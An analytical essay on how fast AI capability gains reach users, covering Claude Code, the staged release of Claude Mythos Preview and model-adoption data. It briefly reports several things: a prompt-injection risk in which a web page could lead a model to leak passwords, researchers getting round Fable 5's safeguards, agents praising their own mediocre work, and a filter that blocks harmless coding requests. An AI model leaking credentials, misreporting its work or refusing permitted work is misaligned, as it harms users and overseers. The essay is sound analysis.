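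The engineer who ran the experiment first cut the scaffold back drastically, and the results got worse. Removing one component at a time worked better because it showed which parts still helped. He dropped the sprints but kept a planner, which expands a short request into a full specification, and an evaluator, which clicks through the finished app looking for bugs. Without the planner, even Opus 4.6 built apps with fewer features.

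Even Cherny finds it difficult to predict what the next model will make unnecessary. Claude Code's plan mode adds a sentence telling the model not to write code yet. He thought plan mode might be unnecessary within a month, but he was starting about 80% of his own sessions with it. He also said that a year earlier he would have expected the terminal to last three months.

### The bitter lesson

A framed copy of Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* hangs where the Claude Code team sits. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and saw that researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, through search or learning, did much better in the long run. For example, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied more on massive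 search than on human understanding of the game.

Cherny applies this to scaffolds, following a rule he takes from Sutton, "never bet against the model". He estimates that extra scaffold code might improve performance by 10% or 20% in some area, but the next model usually wipes out the gain. A team can therefore do the engineering now or wait a few months and get the improvement from the next model.

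The inference holds for code that tells a model how to think. The index and the sprints both did work that a better model could do for itself. But a temporary gain can be worth the effort. Suppose customers give an agent a million tasks a month and it completes half of them. A scaffold that raises the number completed by 20% adds 100,000 finished tasks a month, or 600,000 before a new model arrives six months later. Sutton was also writing about decades of research, and a startup may not survive six months without a working product.

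### What a better model does not replace

Sutton's lesson applies much less to permissions, because more computing power doesn't determine whose files an agent may open. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case where a better model makes the scaffold more important. Anthropic originally ran the code Claude wrote in the same place where it kept the passwords for customers' systems. Someone who hid malicious instructions in a web page could have got the model to reveal those passwords. Anthropic could have limited what each password allowed, but that assumes the model can't do much damage with limited access, and this assumption gets weaker as models improve. Instead, it moved the passwords to a place the model's code can't reach.

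Tests and review have also lasted. Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is mediocre, and that it is easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work. But the evaluator is not always worth its cost. With Opus 4.6, many tasks no longer needed checking, and the evaluator helped only with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

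Cherny's instructions to Claude show how much still depended on people in early 2026. His personal CLAUDE.md file had two lines. One told Claude to set its code to merge as soon as a colleague approved it, and the other told it to post the code where colleagues would see and approve it. The rest of his instructions were in a file that the whole team shared and added to several times a week.

Customers also have to supply information. Spotify's engineers told Cherny in Anthropic's *Q&A* that Claude Code worked amazingly well on a backend of more than 20 million lines, where indexing had caused problems for earlier tools. But they had to keep revising their CLAUDE.md files until it could work with the company's own tools.

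Osmani makes the strongest claim for scaffolds in *Agent Harness Engineering*, where he says that a decent model with a great scaffold beats a great model with a bad one. He bases this on his own projects. It is probably true of models released close together, but AutoGPT's successors still needed better models even with a great scaffold. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), two Anthropic staff members take a middle position, saying that agents still need a scaffold and that it has to change as models improve.

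Faster coding also moves the bottleneck. Anthropic reports that the number of code changes it merged each day grew more than tenfold, and that the system that stores and combines them then became its biggest obstacle to development. Anthropic took five months to replace it.

### Training the model and the product together

Cherny's prototype used the public API, so Anthropic had no technical head start in September 2024. He said there was a "product overhang", meaning the model could already do more than any product allowed. StackBlitz was building Bolt on the same model at the time. Anthropic's advantage came later, once its researchers used Claude Code every day. Wu said the researchers ran into the model's failures themselves, which made those failures easier to correct in training.

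Wallstreetcn's *拆解Anthropic* gives an older example of this. In July 2023, users complained that Claude 2 was bad at following instructions. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's first technical product manager, and her team read failed tasks that users had agreed to share. The model's failure to write valid JSON, a strict format that software uses to exchange data, caused about 80% of these early complaints. One missing bracket could stop an agent at its first tool call. The original complaint was too vague to train against, but a program can automatically check whether JSON is valid.

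An outside company can report such failures too, but it can't decide which ones the laboratory fixes. It may also have to work around habits that the model picked up from Claude Code, as Cognition perhaps did with Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic has often changed the model and the product together. The preview of Claude Code came out with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the general release with the first Claude 4 models. Sonnet 4.5 arrived in September 2025 with the Claude Agent SDK, which lets other companies build on Claude Code's scaffold. Opus 4.6 came in February 2026 with teams of agents that work in parallel. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5 available in Claude Code on 30 June 2026, the day it announced the model (*Introducing Claude Sonnet 5*, 2026).

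The disadvantage of Claude Code is that it depends on one supplier. When Anthropic's models fall behind for a few months, Claude Code's users have to change products to get a better model, while Cursor's users can pick one from another company.

### Revenue before and after Opus 4.5

Many programmers date a large capability jump to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025. Cherny said it had written all his code since then. The August revenue figure below is an estimate by the data firm TickerTrends, cited in DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). The other revenue figures come from *How Claude Code is built* (2025), Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) and an Anthropic announcement quoted by Willison (2026).

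| Date | Claude Code's annualised revenue | Average monthly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2025 | Over $0.5 billion | – |
| 1 January 2026 | About $1.2 billion | About 25% |
| 12 February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | About 65% |
| End of March 2026 | Over $6 billion | About 75% |
| End of April 2026 | Over $10 billion | About 65% |
| June 2026 | Over $14 billion | About 20% |
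| 10 August 2026 | $15.1 billion | About 5% |

The January figure is inferred from Anthropic's statement that revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year. Willison argues that the company's figures are believable because lying about them to investors would be securities fraud. Annualising can still exaggerate a short surge, since an extra $500 million in one month adds $6 billion to annualised revenue.

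Growth clearly sped up after Opus 4.5, whereas Cursor's revenue showed no such change in early 2025. Higher spending per user explains little of the rise to February, because the number of weekly users had also doubled since 1 January. But other changes may also have contributed. Opus 4.5 cost much less per token than earlier Opus models, Anthropic kept adding features, and Claude Code got a lot of publicity over the Christmas holidays, when many programmers had time to try it. One of Cherny's interviewers had been using it for only three weeks and couldn't believe he had waited since November. If that was typical, even keen users took about two months to benefit from a model that was in the product from the start.

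Use inside Anthropic is better evidence that capability mattered, because employees didn't pay and already knew the product. Cherny said that use there was already growing exponentially and then grew even faster. His dates are a little uncertain. In June 2026 he said he had written no code by hand for about eight months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*). That means he stopped around October 2025, before Opus 4.5 was publicly available. He may have misremembered, or already have been using the model.

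In the summer of 2026, a new model did not produce another surge in Claude Code's revenue, even though millions of people already used the product. Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, according to Latent Space's *Claude Code’s Next Era* (2026), but TickerTrends' estimate of Claude Code's revenue rose only from $14.26 billion on 6 July to $14.35 billion on 27 July. DoNews suggests that Claude Code had already won most of the developers who were easiest to convert. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower growth that quarter partly to people disliking Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and also mentions data retention, competition and the season.

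Lower prices may have hidden some growth in use. Sonnet 5 came close to Opus 4.8's performance for less money, and Anthropic sold it to developers at a third below its normal price until the end of August. Opus 5.5 then cut the cost of a task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). If a $10 task now costs $6, customers have to run two-thirds more tasks for revenue to stay the same. By November Anthropic was also offering large discounts, as The Information's *Anthropic Is Pushing New Products, and Big Discounts* reports.

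Anthropic's total revenue still rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $16.8 billion, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. Claude Code accounted for a little over a fifth of the company's annualised revenue in late July. Most of the rest came from selling models, including to companies whose products compete with Claude Code.

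### Codex and the outside companies

OpenAI also trains models for its own coding agent, Codex, and names some of them after it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* lists the releases of GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 together. In August 2026 the head of Codex said that the product had passed 20 million weekly users, up from a reported 10 million in July. OpenAI had put Codex inside ChatGPT, which gave it a large existing audience.

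That number probably overstates how many people use Codex to program, because OpenAI's July milestones combined Codex users with users of ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks. TickerTrends estimated that Codex grew 20.8% in four weeks, which is far short of doubling, while Claude Code grew 5.2%. Huxiu notes that nobody has published how many Codex users become high-paying business customers.

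Two outside coding companies, Cursor and Cognition, responded by training their own models, while a third, StackBlitz, switched to the Claude Agent SDK. Spotify also uses the SDK, for coding agents that work in the background. Using the SDK is much cheaper, because Anthropic updates the scaffold when its models change. But StackBlitz and Spotify now depend on Anthropic for both the scaffold and the model, so they would have to replace both to switch to another laboratory's model.

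## Claude Mythos Preview: a strong model given first to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave it to only about 50 organisations, and only for work on computer security. Most of them were checking their own software, whereas Casetext had used its private access to GPT-4 to prepare a product for sale. Companies that made products for lawyers or programmers had to wait for access, however well they had prepared.

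### How large the jump was

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares Mythos Preview with three models already on general sale: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Best of the three public models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (hard programming problems) | 53.4% | 57.7% | 77.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions) | 40.0% | 44.4% | 56.8% |
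| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 75.0% | 79.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.3% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 95.2% | 97.6% |

Mythos Preview left 22% of the programming problems unsolved, compared with 42% for the best public model. In contest mathematics, its gain over Opus 4.6 was even larger, but its gain over GPT-5.4, which had already scored 95%, was small. So a company that could buy any laboratory's public models, but not Mythos Preview, missed a large improvement in programming and hardly any in contest mathematics.

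Anthropic also combined many tests into one index. Its models had begun to improve between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before on this index. The range is wide because the figure depends on where the earlier period ends, and because few tests are hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested the model's hacking skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at the first and three of ten at the second. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Both models were well above the trend AISI had measured in February, when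 the length of security tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.

AISI got these results with a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it first tested. Organisations with early access can therefore see a model improve before anyone else has used it.

### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written.

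Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker can exploit), including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic wanted the people who maintain the software to have the model first. Giving a model to a few users and widening access in steps is called staged release. Anthropic's formal safety policy did not require a staged release for Mythos Preview.

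On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic chose organisations based on how much harm faults in their software could do, so a startup couldn't qualify by having a better scaffold.

### How soon the partners had results

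Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had been using AI to look for vulnerabilities since February. Its work with Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, according to a Mozilla post quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported on 21 April, two weeks after Glasswing launched, that Firefox 150 had fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview.

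According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of these bugs, so the gain was in speed. The twelvefold rise may exaggerate the difference between the models, since Mozilla could have searched more of the browser the second time. Mozilla was unusually well placed to benefit because it controls Firefox's code and had already been through the whole process of finding and fixing bugs with a weaker model.

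Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had also tested several models on its own systems before Anthropic invited it to join. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 18 May, describes running Mythos Preview on more than 50 of the company's code repositories. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Although Cloudflare had specialists and early access to Claude Mythos Preview, it needed new software to find faults with the model's help. Ordinary coding agents missed complicated faults and raised too many false alarms, according to ZenML's *Security-Focused LLM Agent Harness for Automated Vulnerability Discovery* (2026). Cloudflare built a scaffold in which agents with narrow jobs search for faults, check them and remove duplicates.

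Anthropic reports that every early partner was using Mythos Preview at large scale within the first weeks. That is a very short diffusion lag, but these organisations had security staff, free use of the model and an obvious job for it. Adoption is harder for an organisation such as a law firm that first has to decide what to do with a new assistant.

### Finding faults and repairing them

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. According to an update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating.

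Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Part of the delay was normal, since maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes the details. But some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The company said a serious bug took two weeks on average to repair. If that average covers only finished repairs, it is too low because it leaves out the slowest cases.

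Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought there was "something fishy" about the data. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he objected that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The low number of repairs has an ordinary explanation, and publishing details of unrepaired faults would help attackers. Given AISI's results, his claim that Mythos is no better than other models is more plausible for GPT-5.5 than for any model on sale in early April.

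It is still hard to know how much the findings matter. The security company VulnCheck points out that maintainers have to judge whether a fault is in reachable code, whether somebody had already found it, and whether it falls outside what the project tries to protect.

Repairs came faster when companies scanned their own code. In April or May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that finds vulnerabilities and suggests fixes. Anthropic reports that in the first three weeks, business customers used it with Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model, to repair more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Many of these were probably less serious than the 530, so the totals aren't directly comparable. But customers who own their code and have staff to change it may make more repairs with a public model than volunteers make with a better one.

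### How long everyone else waited

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it never did. On 9 June it released a newer model of the same class in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 passes requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer restrictions and went to Glasswing partners.

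| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview | −42 |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the programme to about 150 more | 56 |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5 | 63 |
| 12 June | All customers lose Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 66 |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations have Mythos 5 again | 80 |
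| 1 July | The public gets Fable 5 back | 85 |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's best models | 182 |

An ordinary startup therefore got access 63 days after the first partners and 105 days after Anthropic's own staff, and didn't get lasting access until 1 July. Its users waited at least as long. A security startup outside the programme waited longer, because Fable 5 doesn't do the work it needed. It could buy the model's other abilities in June, but may have had to wait for the security skills until the wider programme in October, about six months after the launch.

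The wait looks shorter if GPT-5.5 counts as a comparable model. Harvey was already reporting GPT-5.5's score on its legal test in April, and AISI rated the model's security skills close to Mythos Preview's. Anthropic evidently disagreed with that rating, since it wrote on 22 May that models with similar security skills would "soon" be more widely available. For general work, the release of Fable 5 is the safer date to use as the end of the wait.

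Nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted that date from what the company had published. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had the safeguards needed to release such a model to everyone, and a week later it announced that its own safeguards were good enough.

### Withdrawals and shortages

The public had access to Fable 5 for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

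The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that several less capable models could find the same faults. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls 18 days after the cut-off. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter that blocks harmless coding requests more often. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

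A product that had switched to Fable 5 on release day had to switch back within the week. Anthropic's other models still worked, so a company that had kept its old prompts and tests could recover quickly. A laboratory can also cut off a single company, as Anthropic did with the coding startup Windsurf, which is worse for that company because its competitors keep the model.

Even a generally available model may be in short supply. Anthropic expected very high demand for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge subscribers extra until the company had enough computing capacity. When the model came back in July, most subscribers could spend up to half their weekly allowance on it for a week before paying extra. Companies paying by the token through the API had full access from the first day, so the shortage mainly affected people with fixed-price plans.

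Prices also restrict use. A job in which an agent reads a million tokens and writes 100,000 would have cost $37.50 with Mythos Preview at the partners' price and $15 with Fable 5. With Mythos 5.2, a later version, it costs $12 at the starting prices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview for safety, but the high price suggests that the model was also expensive to run. A general release in April might have run into the same shortage.

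### The arguments over staged release

Anthropic's case depends on defenders having enough time. In June it expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If maintainers repair the worst faults before then, attackers with those models will find less to exploit. Slow repairs make a head start more valuable, but 63 days was too short to finish them. Blocking security work in Fable 5 gave defenders more time, though not against GPT-5.5 or its successors.

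The main objection is that Anthropic was favouring some companies over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and their smaller competitors may have had no model as good. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not name the organisations it added in June, which makes its choices hard to check. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times report that these organisations came from countries friendly to the United States. A hospital in another country may run the same vulnerable software and have to wait for someone else to repair it.

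Two things limited the unfairness. The terms allowed partners to use Mythos Preview only for security, so Google and Microsoft weren't supposed to build office software with it. And when a partner fixes widely used code, everyone who installs the update benefits.

Neither limit applied to Anthropic, whose staff had used the model daily since February. In a survey, they estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. METR's first trial with Cursor is a good reason to distrust such estimates, and Anthropic thought the model less than doubled the overall pace of its research. But even a modest gain would compound while Anthropic's competitors and customers waited. Anthropic got the largest head start, as it would have under any release plan that began with internal use.

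There is a strong case for holding back the model's security skills, but it doesn't justify keeping the rest of the model from a legal or coding startup. Fable 5's safeguards later separated the two. If Anthropic had had those safeguards in April, it would have had no safety reason to make most startups wait.

### What preparation was worth without access

The startup in the earlier example spends $3 million for a head start worth $10 million, so it needs a better than 30% chance of success. If it also has to pay its staff $200,000 a month while it waits for access to a restricted model, the 63-day wait adds about $420,000 and raises the chance it needs to 34%.

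Competitors with access hurt the startup more. If they take half the value of the head start before the startup can begin selling, the remaining $5 million justifies the cost only if the chance of success is above 68%. Preparation keeps its full value only if competitors are also waiting for access. Some product makers waited less because Anthropic let selected customers test Fable 5 before its release. One of them, the payments company Stripe, reported that the model made changes throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

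A company without access does best to build something that is already useful with a public model, as Mozilla's work with Opus 4.6 was. It then loses little if the better model arrives late, and it has working tests and trained staff when the model comes. Building a finished product that needs the restricted model is much riskier, because the company controls neither when the model becomes available nor on what terms.

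Even then, a security startup may not be able to switch models. Customers were using Claude Security with Opus 4.7 in May, and it now runs on Mythos 5.2. A startup that sells a competing scanner has to apply to Anthropic before it can use the same model.

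## Could prepared products bring a sudden jump to users at once?

Suppose a laboratory releases a far better model tomorrow and, unlike Claude Mythos Preview, sells it to anyone. Harvey and Devin could probably offer the model the same day, as they have with smaller improvements. It is much less clear how many people would be using the new capability a month later. That depends mostly on how many potential users already have a product that can use it, and on whether a better model would also help the others get one sooner.

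### Aschenbrenner's remote worker

The best-known argument for an abrupt change comes from Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, expected chatbots to develop into something like a "drop-in remote worker". They would need enough context to learn a job as a new employee does, more computation for thinking before they answer, and full use of a computer. His argument about integration goes roughly like this:

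1. A model that can do only parts of a job needs a lot of work around it. Somebody has to build the scaffold and rearrange the job so that people do the rest.
2. This work is slow, so firms get much less from such a model than it could in principle give them.
3. A model that works like a remote employee needs far less of it, because it can use the firm's email, files and ordinary software.
4. That model may arrive before firms have finished adapting to its weaker predecessors. They would then go from making little use of weak models to making full use of a strong one, and the economic gain would come abruptly.

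The last step doesn't require a sudden jump in the models. Dubach explains in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Aschenbrenner forecasts steady exponential growth. In that forecast, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or tenfold a year together, and better use of the models adds more. Gains could still be abrupt if models passed a point where integration became easy.

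If the new model needs hardly any scaffold, the scaffolds that companies built early are worth little, and those companies' head start consists of contracts, permissions and customers' habits.

*The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* expresses more doubt than Aschenbrenner about whether the trends will continue, but calls his timelines "strangely slow" from the point where drop-in workers exist.

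### Narayanan and Kapoor's bottlenecks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposing position in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI's effects to take time because organisations and institutions change slowly. They don't expect the effects to be small, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

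*AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training the next language model is invention, using it to build a better legal research tool is innovation, and convincing large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides of the same title further divide diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

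A prepared product changes the order of these stages. StackBlitz had a prototype of Bolt before any model could run it, so much of the innovation came before the invention. Harvey had signed up law firms before GPT-5.4 existed, so some of the early adoption did too. But people can't fully adapt their work to a capability they haven't seen. The cases of Bolt and Harvey are therefore consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, provided that adaptation is the longest stage.

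A May 2025 post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, is subtitled "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". Aschenbrenner thinks there is such a threshold, roughly where a model can do a remote employee's job.

In November 2026 the two updated their view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The paper charts how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the bottlenecks. The three put many AI chief executives high on the first and low on the second, and themselves high on both. They now call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly.

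Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues therefore ask how to make the trials faster. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, applies this to ordinary companies. He thinks approval chains, procurement rules and professional norms now delay the use of AI more than limits in its capability do. Some of those rules exist for good reasons but others are just habit, so a determined company could remove some of the delay before a better model arrives.

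*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from slow beginnings, since AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies. The objection is fair because firms' slow adoption of weak models is little evidence of how quickly they would adopt a much stronger one. Both sides agree that integration is slow now, but they disagree about how much of the delay a better model would remove.

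### How quickly developers change models

Some of the best data on uptake come from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. Developers can switch models by changing only the model name in their request. In *State of AI* (2025), Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues studied more than 100 trillion tokens of this traffic, mostly from the year to November 2025. They work for OpenRouter and a16z, one of Harvey's investors.

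They found that capable new open-weight models often reached large-scale use within weeks and kept their gains after the launch, which suggests that developers were using them for real work. Earlier that year, Fradkin (2025) had similarly found that use of a new model rose fast and levelled off within weeks.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) shows that users quickly left older models for newer ones. None of the ten leading models of December 2025 existed in February. They handled about 30% of OpenRouter's tokens in September and about 60% in December. Among programmers, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and then to 4.5, immediately after each release. Anthropic's new Sonnet models took most of their use from older Sonnet models, as one would expect if developers were upgrading the model and leaving the rest of their product unchanged.

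Reasoning models were a bigger change and spread more slowly. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and released the full version on 5 December. The improvement was about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 on the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used. Reasoning models handled a negligible share of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 and did not pass half until late that year, according to Aubakirova and colleagues.

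This is good evidence against instant spread, because these developers could switch more easily than almost anyone. Many developers probably had no task that needed long reasoning, or were waiting for the price to fall, which it did quickly. Laboratories also built reasoning into later flagship models, so some developers got it through an ordinary upgrade. The lag therefore depended on which models were on sale as well as on what developers were ready for.

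Most work doesn't use the best model, so a jump in the best model's capability changes little for users who are already satisfied with weaker ones. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on the index, but 90% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored about 0.6 or less. Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap on Microsoft's Azure, which probably has more large, established customers. Programmers used models close to the best available, while translation ran on much weaker and cheaper ones.

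Developers can also move quickly to cheaper models. Proprietary models averaged about 70% of OpenRouter's tokens in the year to November 2025. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two categories differ slightly, but not enough to explain the drop. A startup called Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. Such switching shows that developers respond to prices, but not that they will adopt a stronger, more expensive model just as fast.

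However, there is some evidence that developers wait for a jump. Aubakirova and colleagues counted how many of each month's new users of a model were still active later. Of those who first used Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, about 40% were still active in the fifth month, far more than in later groups. Their explanation is that developers keep a stock of problems no model has solved, try each new model on them, and stay with the first one that works. They call this the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect.

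A developer with such a problem ready is a prepared adopter, like StackBlitz with its shelved prototype. Early users tend to be keener than later ones, which could explain part of this pattern but not all of it, because the first users of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick left as quickly as everyone else.

### Why OpenRouter's customers are unusual

OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers are mostly app developers, often at young companies. Lisk (2026) chose to study it in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* partly because technical obstacles to switching models are low there. This is useful for studying competition between models, but it makes OpenRouter a poor guide to how fast everyone else switches. People who expect to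 use the same model for years have little reason to pay a 5.5% fee for easy switching.

The data also count tokens instead of people. Programming grew from 11% of OpenRouter's tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year, and a typical programming request is several times longer than other requests. One busy coding app can use more tokens than thousands of occasional users. When the app's maker changes the model, all the app's users appear to switch at once, even if none of them works any differently.

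OpenRouter's figures leave out companies' internal systems and models that people run themselves. A talk on the Azure and OpenRouter data, announced on Bay Area Science, reported that the speed of adoption varies substantially by industry and firm size.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced models their makers had retired. An estimated 82% came after the shutdown date, and the median change came 39 days after it. Most of the changes were tiny. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of six new lines of code, compared with 63 for those with agents or tools and 693 for those with fine-tuned models. Projects that already had software for switching between suppliers were almost as likely to be late as the rest.

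Kim's sample makes developers look slower than they are. It leaves out anyone who had moved to a better model a year earlier simply because it was better, since they had nothing left to replace. Some of the late projects may also not have been in use. Only 40% of the genuine changes after a shutdown were repairs to something that had broken in production. Still, the study covers thousands of projects whose owners could have made a six-line change in time but didn't.

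Scientists seem to be slower still. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked 62 models through 108,000 papers and found that use of models released since 2022 peaks one to two years after release, down from three to four years for models released before 2020. Part of this lag is the time it takes to finish and publish a study.

ChatGPT is a useful test because it was released suddenly and took almost no preparation to use. From the end of 2022, any medical researcher could open it in a browser for free. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) looked for its influence in papers on medRxiv, where medical researchers post work before peer review, by counting em dashes, which language models tend to overuse. The count barely changed in 2023, then rose in 2024 and 2025. The paper suggests that researchers were cautious and that later models wrote better, but can't separate the two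 causes. The count misses people who used ChatGPT only for ideas or who edited its punctuation, so it probably dates the change too late.

### A calculation with two groups of users

A simple model with invented inputs combines the fast and slow groups. Suppose 20% of potential users have a prepared product. Half of them start using the new capability within 7 days of its release, while half of those without a prepared product start within 540 days. The lags are exponential, meaning that in each group a constant proportion of those who haven't started do so each day.

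Let p be the share of people with a prepared product, and f the fraction of those whose product can actually make use of the jump. The others in that group follow the slow path. With q = p × f, and median lags of a days for the fast path and b for the slow one, the share of people using the capability after t days is

q × (1 − 2^(−t/a)) + (1 − q) × (1 − 2^(−t/b)).

After 30 days, 95% of people on the fast path and 3.8% of those on the slow path have started. If every prepared product fits, the total is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 3.8%, or about 22%. If only 30% of them fit, 6% of people are on the fast path and the total falls to about 9%.

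The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Every prepared product fits | 30% of them fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 9% |
| Median lag on the fast path is 60 days | 9% | 5% |
| Median lag on the slow path is 180 days | 28% | 16% |
| 5% of people have a prepared product | 8% | 5% |
| 50% of people have a prepared product | 49% | 17% |
| Count after a year instead of 30 days | 50% | 41% |

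Once the fast lag is down to a week, shortening it further hardly matters. Halving it to three and a half days would raise the first figure from 22% to 23%, while increasing the share of people with a suitable product by ten percentage points would add about nine points. The number of customers that product makers sign up before a release therefore affects the total much more than whether they offer the new model on release day.

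Even in the favourable case, it takes about a year before half of people are using the capability, compared with a year and a half if nobody had prepared. The 20% figure may also be too high outside programming. Contrary Research estimates that 15% of lawyers actively use AI in their daily work, and many of them use products that might not suit a particular jump.

Token use and revenue could rise far more suddenly than the number of people using the new capability. Suppose each person with a prepared product uses 16 times as many tokens as anyone else would. The 20% of people with these products then account for 80% of potential use. After 30 days, about 77% of that potential use would involve the new capability, although only 22% of people had started using it. An AI company could accurately report a sudden, large rise in demand while most people's work was unchanged.

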